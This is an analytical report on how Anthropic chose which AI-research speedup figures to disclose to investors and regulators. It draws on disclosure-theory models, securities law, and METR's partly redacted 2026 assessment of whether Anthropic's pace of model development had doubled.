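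The largest multiple comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test is useful for comparing models with each other and with people, but the multiple depends on how slow the original code was. If Anthropic had started with code twice as fast, the same final program would have scored about 26x. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the result as a real-world training speedup.

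Another footnote shows how much the selection of cases can matter. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If researchers faced equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the figure would be about 42%. Anthropic published both results, but the chart shows only the first.

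The June report has no figure for the pace of Anthropic's research as a whole. The closest figure comes from a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

These figures appeal to investors, and Fortune noted that Anthropic published them while preparing to go public. They also support Anthropic's argument in the same report that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. A company making that argument does not need its research to look slow, so a regulator should not apply the usual scepticism. If Anthropic chose its June figures to impress readers, the figures it left out were probably lower.

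### The September index

On 17 September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work and is fully autonomous in none of it.

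IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If the rating model tends to overrate Claude's contribution, the index will be too high. Comparisons with earlier months will also be wrong if that tendency varies with the kind of work.

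The index doesn't measure speed. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Claude can lead a task without finishing it any sooner than a person would. Suppose the 26% that Claude leads used to take 26% of working time, and Claude now does it instantly. By Amdahl's law, that alone would give a speedup of 1.35x. The work on which Claude collaborates could add much more, or very little.

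The share can also rise because people take on new work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and Claude leads 10 of them. The team then adds 20 minor tasks it would previously have skipped, and Claude leads them all. Claude's share rises from 10% to 25%, although the original work is no faster.

Anthropic also reported how it divided its computing power during one week in July. Mint reports that safety work used 6% of the computing power for AI research, and 12% of the part used for research driven by AI. Anthropic said that safety research generally needs less computing power than training the most capable models. Here too, an outsider doesn't know how many weeks of data Anthropic had to choose from, or whether that week was typical.

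The index suits an audience that wants openness, and it came out five days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. It could become more useful to a regulator over time. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish these metrics regularly, and a company that keeps publishing the same measure by the same method loses much of its freedom to choose which figure to release.

### The system cards

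A *system card* is the document in which a developer describes a new model and the safety tests run on it. Five days after the index appeared, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". The estimate of at least 1.5x that thezvi noted comes from the same document.

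Anthropic added that external testing had produced consistent findings. One tester, METR, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It stated that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. The external testing therefore somewhat supports Anthropic's judgement that its models were still far from replacing its researchers, but is weaker evidence about whether the company's pace had doubled.

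In early October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a budget model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes it as designed for quick, repetitive work. Haiku's system card reported an acceleration of about 1.7x in the company's progress. This figure has little to do with Haiku, so someone following the pace of AI research might not think to look for it there.

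Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's later estimate of 1.9x was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. One of them had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express. Leaving out unreleased models lowers the figure when they are the developer's best. A developer may do this innocently, because a new model may not have a full set of test scores yet. But a regulator that wants early warning most needs to know about unreleased models.

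The system cards are written for readers who want to know whether Anthropic is within its own safety limits, and a low figure reassures them. A regulator that assumed in June that the missing figures were lower should now suspect they are higher.

### What counts as 2x

Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for automated AI research. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it, because the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and had not caused "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". By September, the system card expressed the second test as a sustained, AI-attributable 2x acceleration. A developer near the threshold can still be above or below it depending on the definitions, even though the number makes the test look precise.

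The word "attributable" makes a large difference. Suppose research is twice as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, which is METR's rough estimate of AI's share at Anthropic. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2x, so the AI-attributable speedup is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7x. With the same 80% share, the total speedup would have to reach about 2.7x for the AI-attributable speedup to be 2x.

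The choice of reference period can push the result the other way. If AI already made research 1.2 times as fast during the reference period, and has since sped it up by a further factor of 1.7, research is now 2.04 times as fast as it would be without AI. The developer is below the threshold if it counts only the change since the reference period, but above it if it counts the whole effect of AI.

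The threshold also needs a standard of proof. METR's estimate of 1.9x has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, so it neither establishes that Anthropic's pace has doubled nor rules it out. If later estimates are proportionally as uncertain, the interval will exclude 2x only when the estimate is above about 2.5x or below about 1.4x. Anthropic's statement that its measures "do not show" a 2x acceleration could therefore be true even if its pace had doubled. The word "sustained" adds another delay, because it takes several months of results to distinguish a lasting change from one unusually good model.

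A developer that can settle these definitions after seeing the results is in the same position as the developer with four indicators. Suppose four definitions are each equally likely to give anything from 1x to 3x, independently of one another. The average of the four will be above 2x half the time, but 15 times out of 16, at least one will be below 2x. A regulator should therefore give more weight to a 2x test whose definitions the developer fixed and published in advance. This doesn't show that Anthropic picked its definition based on the results.

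Informed people already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's November report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". The report came out six weeks after the Opus 5.5 card and used newer data, so she and Anthropic could both have been right when they wrote. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

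### Figures that an outsider could check

Models of selective disclosure assume that whatever a developer publishes is true. For Anthropic's figures, that assumption depends on whether anyone could catch a false one. The public cannot check most of them because the records are internal. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, even the capability index draws on hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own, and its scores are not directly comparable with the ones Epoch publishes. An auditor with full access could check more, but not everything.

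| Anthropic's statement | What an auditor could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code | The records that attribute each line | Whether research got faster |
| Claude made training code about 52x as fast | The result of running the test again | How much of the gain carries over to real training |
| Staff estimate about 4x the output | The answers staff gave | Whether staff judged correctly |
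| Claude leads 26% of AI research | A sample of tasks, rated again by people | Where collaborating ends and leading begins |
| Progress is about 1.7x as fast | The test scores and the calculation | Whether the index contains the right tests |
| Internal measures do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2x | Every measure that Anthropic hands over | Whether Anthropic has others |

The first five statements are, or could become, figures that an auditor can verify in a narrow sense. The auditor could confirm that Anthropic counted correctly, but would still have to judge what the count implies about speedup. The staff estimate is the weakest because checking the answers does not correct an error that most of the staff share.

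The sixth statement differs from the others because it covers all of Anthropic's internal measures. An auditor could disprove it by finding one measure that shows a sustained 2x speedup attributable to AI, but could confirm it only with a complete list of those measures. It is much like a claim by Milgrom's salesman that he has reported everything he knows.

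## When investors and regulators read the same figure

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it put some of its highest coding figures in the prospectus for investors. In the basic unraveling argument, by contrast, the developers with the highest speedups publish last. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of September's code contributions and that each engineer was adding over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In June, Anthropic had put the increase at about eight times.

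A reported AI research speedup may attract investors and recruits while alarming a regulator. A regulator that doesn't know which of these readers a developer cares about most can't tell which figures the developer would hide.

### When developers want different things

In a simple example, 200 developers have speedups spread evenly from 1x to 3x. Everyone knows that each developer has a verifiable figure, so none can pretend it never measured. 100 of them are courting investors and want outsiders to estimate their speedup as high, while the other 100 fear restrictions and want a low estimate. Outsiders cannot tell which group a developer belongs to.

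If outsiders assume that a silent developer has a speedup of 2x, the 50 investor-minded developers below 2x withhold their figures, and so do the 50 restriction-fearing developers above 2x. These 100 silent developers average 2x, so the estimate is correct, and no other estimate would be. For example, if outsiders assumed 2.6x, the silent developers would be 80 investor-minded developers, averaging 1.8x, and 20 restriction-fearing developers, averaging 2.8x. Their combined average would still be 2x, so the estimate of 2.6x would be too high.

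The silent developers are spread evenly over the whole range, just like developers in general. So the regulator learns nothing about a developer's figure from its silence, even when it is certain that every silent developer is hiding one.

If the two groups differ in size, silence becomes informative again, though only slowly. Let *q* be the share of developers that want a low estimate, and *u* the estimate for silence on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier. The silent developers above *u* have to balance those below it, which means that

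*q*(1 − *u*)² = (1 − *q*)*u*²,

and therefore *u* = √*q* / (√*q* + √(1 − *q*)).

| Share of developers that want to look slow (illustrative) | Estimate for silence | Share of developers silent | Share of the silent above 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.67x | 40% | 13% |
| 50% | 2x | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 2.33x | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.5x | 30% | 75% |

When four in five developers want to look slow, the regulator's estimate for a silent developer is 2.33x, the same as in Dye's model when a quarter of developers had no figure. Modest doubt about developers' motives can therefore protect fast developers about as well as modest doubt about whether they have a figure. If only one in five wants to look slow, silence is reassuring to the regulator, because most silent developers are hiding figures that would disappoint investors.

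Einhorn (2007) studied this kind of doubt in financial markets by assuming that investors don't know whether a manager wants to raise or lower the share price. Managers usually want it higher, but one about to receive share options, for instance, may gain from a low price. Investors therefore can't easily tell whether silence is good or bad news.

### When one developer wants both

Most developers care about investors and regulators at the same time, but that alone does not prevent unraveling. If everyone knows that a developer always gains more from impressing investors than it loses by worrying the regulator, silence implies a low speedup, and if everyone knows the reverse, silence implies a high one. Unraveling can break down when investors matter more at some levels of speedup and the regulator matters more at others.

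Suppose every developer wants investors to think it is fast, but the regulator restricts any developer it estimates at 2.5x or more. The restriction hurts a developer as much as a fall of 1.2x in the investors' estimate. Developers below 1.91x and those at 2.5x or above can then both stay silent, while those in between publish. A developer at 3x could raise the investors' estimate by 1.09x by publishing, but the harm from the restriction would outweigh that gain.

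Out of 200 developers, 91 are silent because their research speedup is low and 50 because it is high. The 141 silent developers average 1.91x, so a regulator that goes by the average has no grounds to restrict them, even though 35% of them are above its threshold.

Wagenhofer (1990) analysed a conflict like this one. In his model, good news raises a firm's share price but may also provoke an opponent into an action that hurts the firm. The firm always has the information, and everyone knows what it wants. He found that full disclosure is always a possible outcome, but there can also be outcomes in which the firm withholds some of what it knows.

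Full disclosure is also possible in the example if investors and the regulator both assume that a silent developer is at 1x, but not if they assume 3x, as the sceptical regulator did earlier. A developer at 1.5x would then stay silent, accept the restriction and let investors think its speedup was twice the true figure. To force disclosure, an audience has to assume whatever is worst for the developer, and when investors also see the figure, that may be a low speedup.

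A developer may also be unsure which audience will matter. In their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe firms that don't know their audience's preferences, such as a firm unsure whether investors or a regulator will receive its disclosure. They point out that this uncertainty alone doesn't stop unraveling, because the firm with the most to gain on average would still publish first. They also assume that firms are averse to risk. Firms with extreme information then stay silent, since publishing could turn out very well or very badly, and firms with moderate information publish.

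Suppose the average speedup is 2x, and investors and regulators both treat that figure as neutral news about a developer. A developer that publishes 2.8x will either gain 0.8x with one audience or lose 0.8x with the other, and it thinks the two outcomes equally likely. If it publishes nothing, both audiences assume 2x, but they dislike uncertainty and treat silence as 0.2x worse than a proven 2x. Suppose also that the developer considers an even chance of gaining or losing 0.5x as bad as a certain loss of 0.2x, and judges larger and smaller gambles in proportion. It will then publish any figure between 1.5x and 2.5x and withhold the rest.

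The silent developers still average 2x, but none of them is close to 2x. Half are above 2.5x, compared with a quarter of all developers. A regulator concerned about extreme speedups therefore has good reason to investigate silent developers here, even though their silence doesn't change its estimate of the average speedup.

Luca and Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling schools the most likely. Bond and Zeng cite this finding, which fits their theory, although countersignaling could also explain why the best schools stay quiet. I doubt we can say how risk-averse AI developers are. They take enormous commercial risks, but a company in the middle of a share sale has good reason to avoid surprises.

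### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. Three days later the company published the June speedup figures. Its shares began trading on 19 November. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

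Investors had a particular reason to care about speedup. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on thezvi, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. An investor who accepts the plan would take a high speedup as evidence that it is working.

Anthropic also presented fast AI-assisted research as a danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes its warnings that flaws could pass from one model to the next, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Infobae adds a warning that Anthropic's measurements lag behind events, so it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. This matters for the knowledge probability, since a developer can be silent about a recent jump in speedup because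 it hasn't detected it yet.

During the sale, Anthropic said in an amendment filed on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its own 2x threshold (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In another amendment, filed on 10 November, it said "we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

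The system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the previous day. In it, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have been less worried than someone who read only the prospectus.

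If Anthropic had only wanted to impress investors, it could have reported the 45-fold increase in code and left out the threshold, which is an awkward thing to boast about. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that crossing the threshold triggers additional safety measures, and that the policy covers acceleration Anthropic anticipates as well as acceleration it has observed.

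The announcement didn't put investors off. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the price range on 10 November as $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic later sold the shares at $83, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that they opened at $111.50. We cannot tell how much of that demand, if any, had to do with speedup, because investors were also reacting to very fast revenue growth.

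Anthropic does not always lean towards high figures either. METR reviewed the company's August public risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV. A regulator therefore cannot assume that Anthropic always wants to look fast or always wants to look slow, and has to consider who each document was for.

### Silence and half-truths in securities law

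A company that sells shares has legal duties to investors, and these affect what a regulator can infer from its silence. The US Supreme Court clarified a limit on those duties in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur kind that an international shipping rule was about to restrict, but it did not discuss the rule with investors. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell sharply, and the investment firm Moab sued.

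The case concerned Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main US rule against securities fraud. The Court held unanimously that investors cannot use it to sue over *pure silence*, even if the company had a duty to report the information. They can sue over a *half-truth*, which is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

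A developer that tells investors nothing about its speedup is therefore fairly safe under this rule, but one that advertises a huge increase in code while withholding a study that found its research barely any faster might not be. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise publishing no speedup figures, high or low. This makes silence from a company with public investors less suspicious, just as doubt about whether the company has a figure does.

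The law is stricter about the documents used to sell new shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, omits an important fact that the law required the company to state. The Court contrasted this with Rule 10b-5(b). No securities rule specifically requires a speedup figure, but a company has to describe the main risks of buying its shares, and these arguably include any acceleration of its research that could lead to an accident or to heavy regulation.

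Fear of lawsuits can also produce high figures. A company risks little from investors by warning of a danger that never arrives, but could face very large claims if it fails to warn them of one that does. Anthropic's statement that it might imminently meet its threshold appeared among the risk factors, where companies have good reason to err on the side of warning. A regulator should take such a statement seriously as a sign that speedup is not low, but not treat it as a precise measurement.

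This protection is also weaker than it looks for anyone relying on the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims or expand its discussion of risks before the sale. The prospect of such questions gives developers some reason to be careful, but the review is not an audit of their research speed.

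In the same filing, a prospectus published on 26 October, Anthropic left blanks where investors expected some results for the quarter ending in September. The previous quarter had been exceptionally strong, so a suspicious investor might have taken the blanks as a sign of bad news. National Law Review thought it plausible that Anthropic had not finished its accounts, and thezvi argued that 26 days was too short to prepare them to the required standard.

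Anthropic supplied most of the missing figures a week later. According to Rijo, revenue had risen from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million had become a loss of $567 million. The suspicious investor would have been partly right about the news but quite possibly wrong about why Anthropic had been silent. Unlike speedup figures, Anthropic's June accounts had an expiry date. They would generally have become too old to use on 13 November, so Anthropic would have needed newer ones to go ahead with the sale after that date.

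### Developers that want to alarm the regulator

A developer may want the regulator to see a high figure, though this report has so far treated investors as the reason to publish one and the regulator as the reason to hide it. A company that wants governments to help slow AI development, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged, needs to persuade them that development is fast. Anthropic's June figures could help persuade governments as well as attract investors, so their publication reveals little about which aim mattered more.

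A company can also want regulation out of self-interest. thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the rest of the industry to slow down too. A rule that binds every developer puts each of them at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone would, and a company that is ahead might even benefit if the rule makes it harder for others to catch up. Either a public-spirited or a commercial motive would lead Anthropic to show the regulator a high figure rather than a low one.

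Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Such a promise is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of what a company will do. The company's structure is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Observer reports that its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. That makes them freer than most executives to disappoint investors, though their own wealth presumably still depends on the share price.

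A regulator can look for clues to what a developer wants by checking whether the company is raising money, what rules it has lobbied for and whether those rules would bind it as tightly as its rivals. These circumstances can change quickly. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, but by the end of September its chief executive had signalled that it would not go ahead, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That decision may have weakened OpenAI's reasons for publishing a high figure or hiding a low one.

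### Reporting to the regulator in private

If developers could send their figures to the regulator confidentially, they could admit to a low speedup without hurting their share price, so they would have no reason to hide it from the regulator. In the example with 200 developers, the 100 that were trying to attract investors would now care only about how the regulator treats them. If all of them preferred light rules, the regulator could again infer a speedup of 3x from silence.

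However, some developers might prefer strict rules. If one developer in five wants to alarm the regulator, *q* is 80%, and the regulator's estimate of a silent developer's speedup rises only from 2x to 2.33x. Private reporting removes doubt about how much a developer cares about investors, but not about what kind of regulation it wants.

Investors may also learn about a confidential figure from the regulator's response. If the regulator publicly restricts the developer after seeing the figure, investors can infer that it was high. A developer that expects this might mind the restriction less, since it is a kind of official confirmation that its research is fast. The regulator could keep its response confidential too, but a cap on automated research at a large company would be hard to hide.

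The regulator could still read whatever developers told investors, which could be very useful. In the earlier example, a developer had four independent indicators of its speedup and published only one. If it gives the regulator its lowest and investors its highest, the regulator can estimate the average of all four by taking the midpoint of the two. This removes 80% of the regulator's uncertainty about the average (again measured as variance), compared with 50% if it sees only the lowest. The midpoint is the best estimate regardless of how many other indicators there are, so the regulator no longer needs to know how many the developer is withholding.

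This works only if the two figures measure speedup on the same scale. A 45-fold increase in code per engineer and a 1.7x acceleration on a capability index are on different scales, so their midpoint of about 23x would be meaningless. The regulator could still ask the developer to explain how both can be true. The developer would have to answer carefully, because it could end up documenting that the figure it gave investors was a misleading half-truth.

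## Trade secrets and redaction: METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer that has to justify a speedup figure may need to show how its research works, and its rivals would learn from that. The managers in Dye's model lose nothing by publishing. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, studied a manager who is known to have the information but loses something by publishing it, for example because competitors can use it. He found that such a manager publishes only news good enough to outweigh the loss.

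### When publishing has a cost

Suppose again that speedups lie evenly between 1x and 3x and that every developer has a verifiable figure and wants a low estimate. This time, publishing hurts a developer as much as an increase of 0.2x in the regulator's estimate would. That harm is its *disclosure cost*. A developer at the cutoff *c* must be indifferent between publishing, which is as bad for it as an estimate of *c* + 0.2, and silence, which gives it the average for the silent group:

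*c* + 0.2 = (*c* + 3)/2,

so *c* = 2.6. Developers between 2.6x and 3x stay silent, and the regulator estimates them all at 2.8x. A developer at 2.7x knows that this estimate is too high, but correcting it would gain 0.1x and cost 0.2x.

| Disclosure cost (illustrative) | Cutoff | Estimate for silence | Share of developers silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05x | 2.9x | 2.95x | 5% |
| 0.2x | 2.6x | 2.8x | 20% |
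| 0.5x | 2x | 2.5x | 50% |
| 1x | 1x | 2x | 100% |

When the cost is small, silence is still strong evidence of a high speedup, because slow developers have no reason to keep quiet. In Dye's model, by contrast, some slow developers are always silent because they have nothing to publish. When the cost reaches 1x, no developer publishes and the regulator learns nothing.

A regulator will rarely know a developer's disclosure cost, which makes silence much more ambiguous. Suppose half of developers have a cost of 0.2x and the other half, with more valuable secrets, have a cost of 1x. The regulator's estimate for silence falls to 2.28x. Developers with the higher cost now withhold any figure above 1.28x, so a silent developer could be at 1.4x or at 3x. Developers with the lower cost also benefit, because they can pass for companies protecting a secret, and their cutoff drops from 2.6x to 2.08x.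 Only 38% of silent developers are above 2.5x, compared with all of them when everyone's cost was 0.2x.

The cost of disclosure may also be higher for faster developers because they have more to teach their rivals. If it is 0.2x for a developer at 2x and rises steadily to 0.4x at 3x, the cutoff is 2.43x instead of 2.6x.

Rivals learn little from a speedup figure alone, but they may learn a great deal from the evidence that makes it believable. Suppose the disclosure cost of publishing a figure with its evidence is 0.5x, so every developer above 2x stays silent. If an outsider whom the regulator trusts can examine the evidence privately and publish only the result, the cost might fall to 0.05x, and developers up to 2.9x would then publish. Anthropic's 2026 arrangement with METR was roughly this kind of private review.

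### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it.

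thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw. Anthropic provided test scores for internal models, measures of how efficiently it trained them, records of computing power and headcount, and the amount it spent on running agents. METR also saw staff surveys, counts of code, internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and Anthropic's own analyses of the questions METR was asking. It interviewed about 15 key staff, on a list of topics agreed in advance that left out particularly sensitive ones. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR were, in its view, the company's best informed on how to measure acceleration.

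In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR because it considered it too sensitive. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. It therefore relied mainly on Anthropic's own measurements. It could check these for inconsistencies, but it would have struggled to notice a measurement that nobody mentioned.

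According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR does not accept payment for its work and relies on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It also needs their permission for future assessments, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. In this case, METR still reached a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic than the one the company had published in August.

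The result also went against METR's expectations. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out and because progress depends partly on computing power, which AI researchers cannot increase by working faster. A reviewer that expected an acceleration would have been more likely to see one in ambiguous data.

### How fast, and why

METR concluded that, in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

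The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x), so the company had made about two years' worth of past progress in one. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Lorica reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that the estimate falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny says METR explained the lower figure in two ways. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

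The estimate also relies on models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when the Mythos models arrived. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. An outsider could not have reached METR's estimate by testing Anthropic's products.

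A ratio of two rates can also be high because the earlier rate was low. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, a speedup of 1.9x. If weak models had held the earlier rate down, and 13 points would have been more typical, the underlying speedup is only about 1.5x. METR accepts that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the company's progress because it favours tasks with checkable answers. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

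METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. That share of the increase from 1x to 1.9x would make the AI-attributable speedup about 1.6x. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

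Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR did think the surveys and interviews were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. They are also consistent with speedups of many other sizes, so they add little to the index.

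METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion. Its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A regulator planning ahead would want to know why, but the public cannot read METR's explanation.

### What Anthropic removed

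METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR stated its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

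The redacted material included most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. NDTV reports that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

A reader who trusts METR would be wrong to raise its 2x estimate to allow for the redactions, because METR had read the redacted evidence before it settled on that figure. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would raise it, since he assumes that any gap hides something unfavourable. thezvi takes METR to be hinting that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. The redacted evidence may have made METR surer that AI is the cause, but METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its overall range of 1.3x to 3x is wider than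 the index's interval. If the redacted evidence had pointed strongly in one direction, we would expect METR to have sounded more certain.

A reader who doesn't trust METR has much less evidence to rely on, little more than the index. Depending on how one analyses it, the index is consistent with anything from a 10% acceleration to almost a tripling.

### The August risk report

Anthropic had published its own view in August, in a report on the risks from its models. METR also read a private version, and published a separate review on the same day as its main assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had judged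 that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below 2x. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2x, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR therefore concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, a verdict that NDTV quoted.

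"Less than two" is the kind of true but vague statement that Milgrom's proof covers. A trusting reader who considered every speedup from 1x to 2x equally likely would have settled on 1.5x. A sceptical reader would have assumed the highest speedup the statement allowed, just below 2x, which almost exactly matched Anthropic's private estimate. But even the sceptic would not have learned that Anthropic was privately unsure whether the speedup was below 2x, because the public version gave a firm answer. With a central estimate so close to 2x, there must have been a considerable chance that the true figure was higher, even if Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high.

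Trade secrets do not explain this omission well. A rival would have learned almost nothing about Anthropic's methods from an admission that it might have passed 2x. Anthropic did have a reason to present itself publicly as below 2x because, as Rodriguez notes, it had planned to take serious steps to prevent theft of its models and to monitor its own AI development by the time it crossed that threshold. That doesn't prove that it chose its words for this reason. Companies often simplify when they write a public version of an internal document, and they can do so carelessly.

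Anthropic showed METR the less flattering private version and allowed METR to publish the comparison. If Anthropic's main aim had been to hide the difference, it could have withheld the private version or used its right to redact.

### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the executive responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff, thought Anthropic had made the right choice, and said the company was still weighing the matter.

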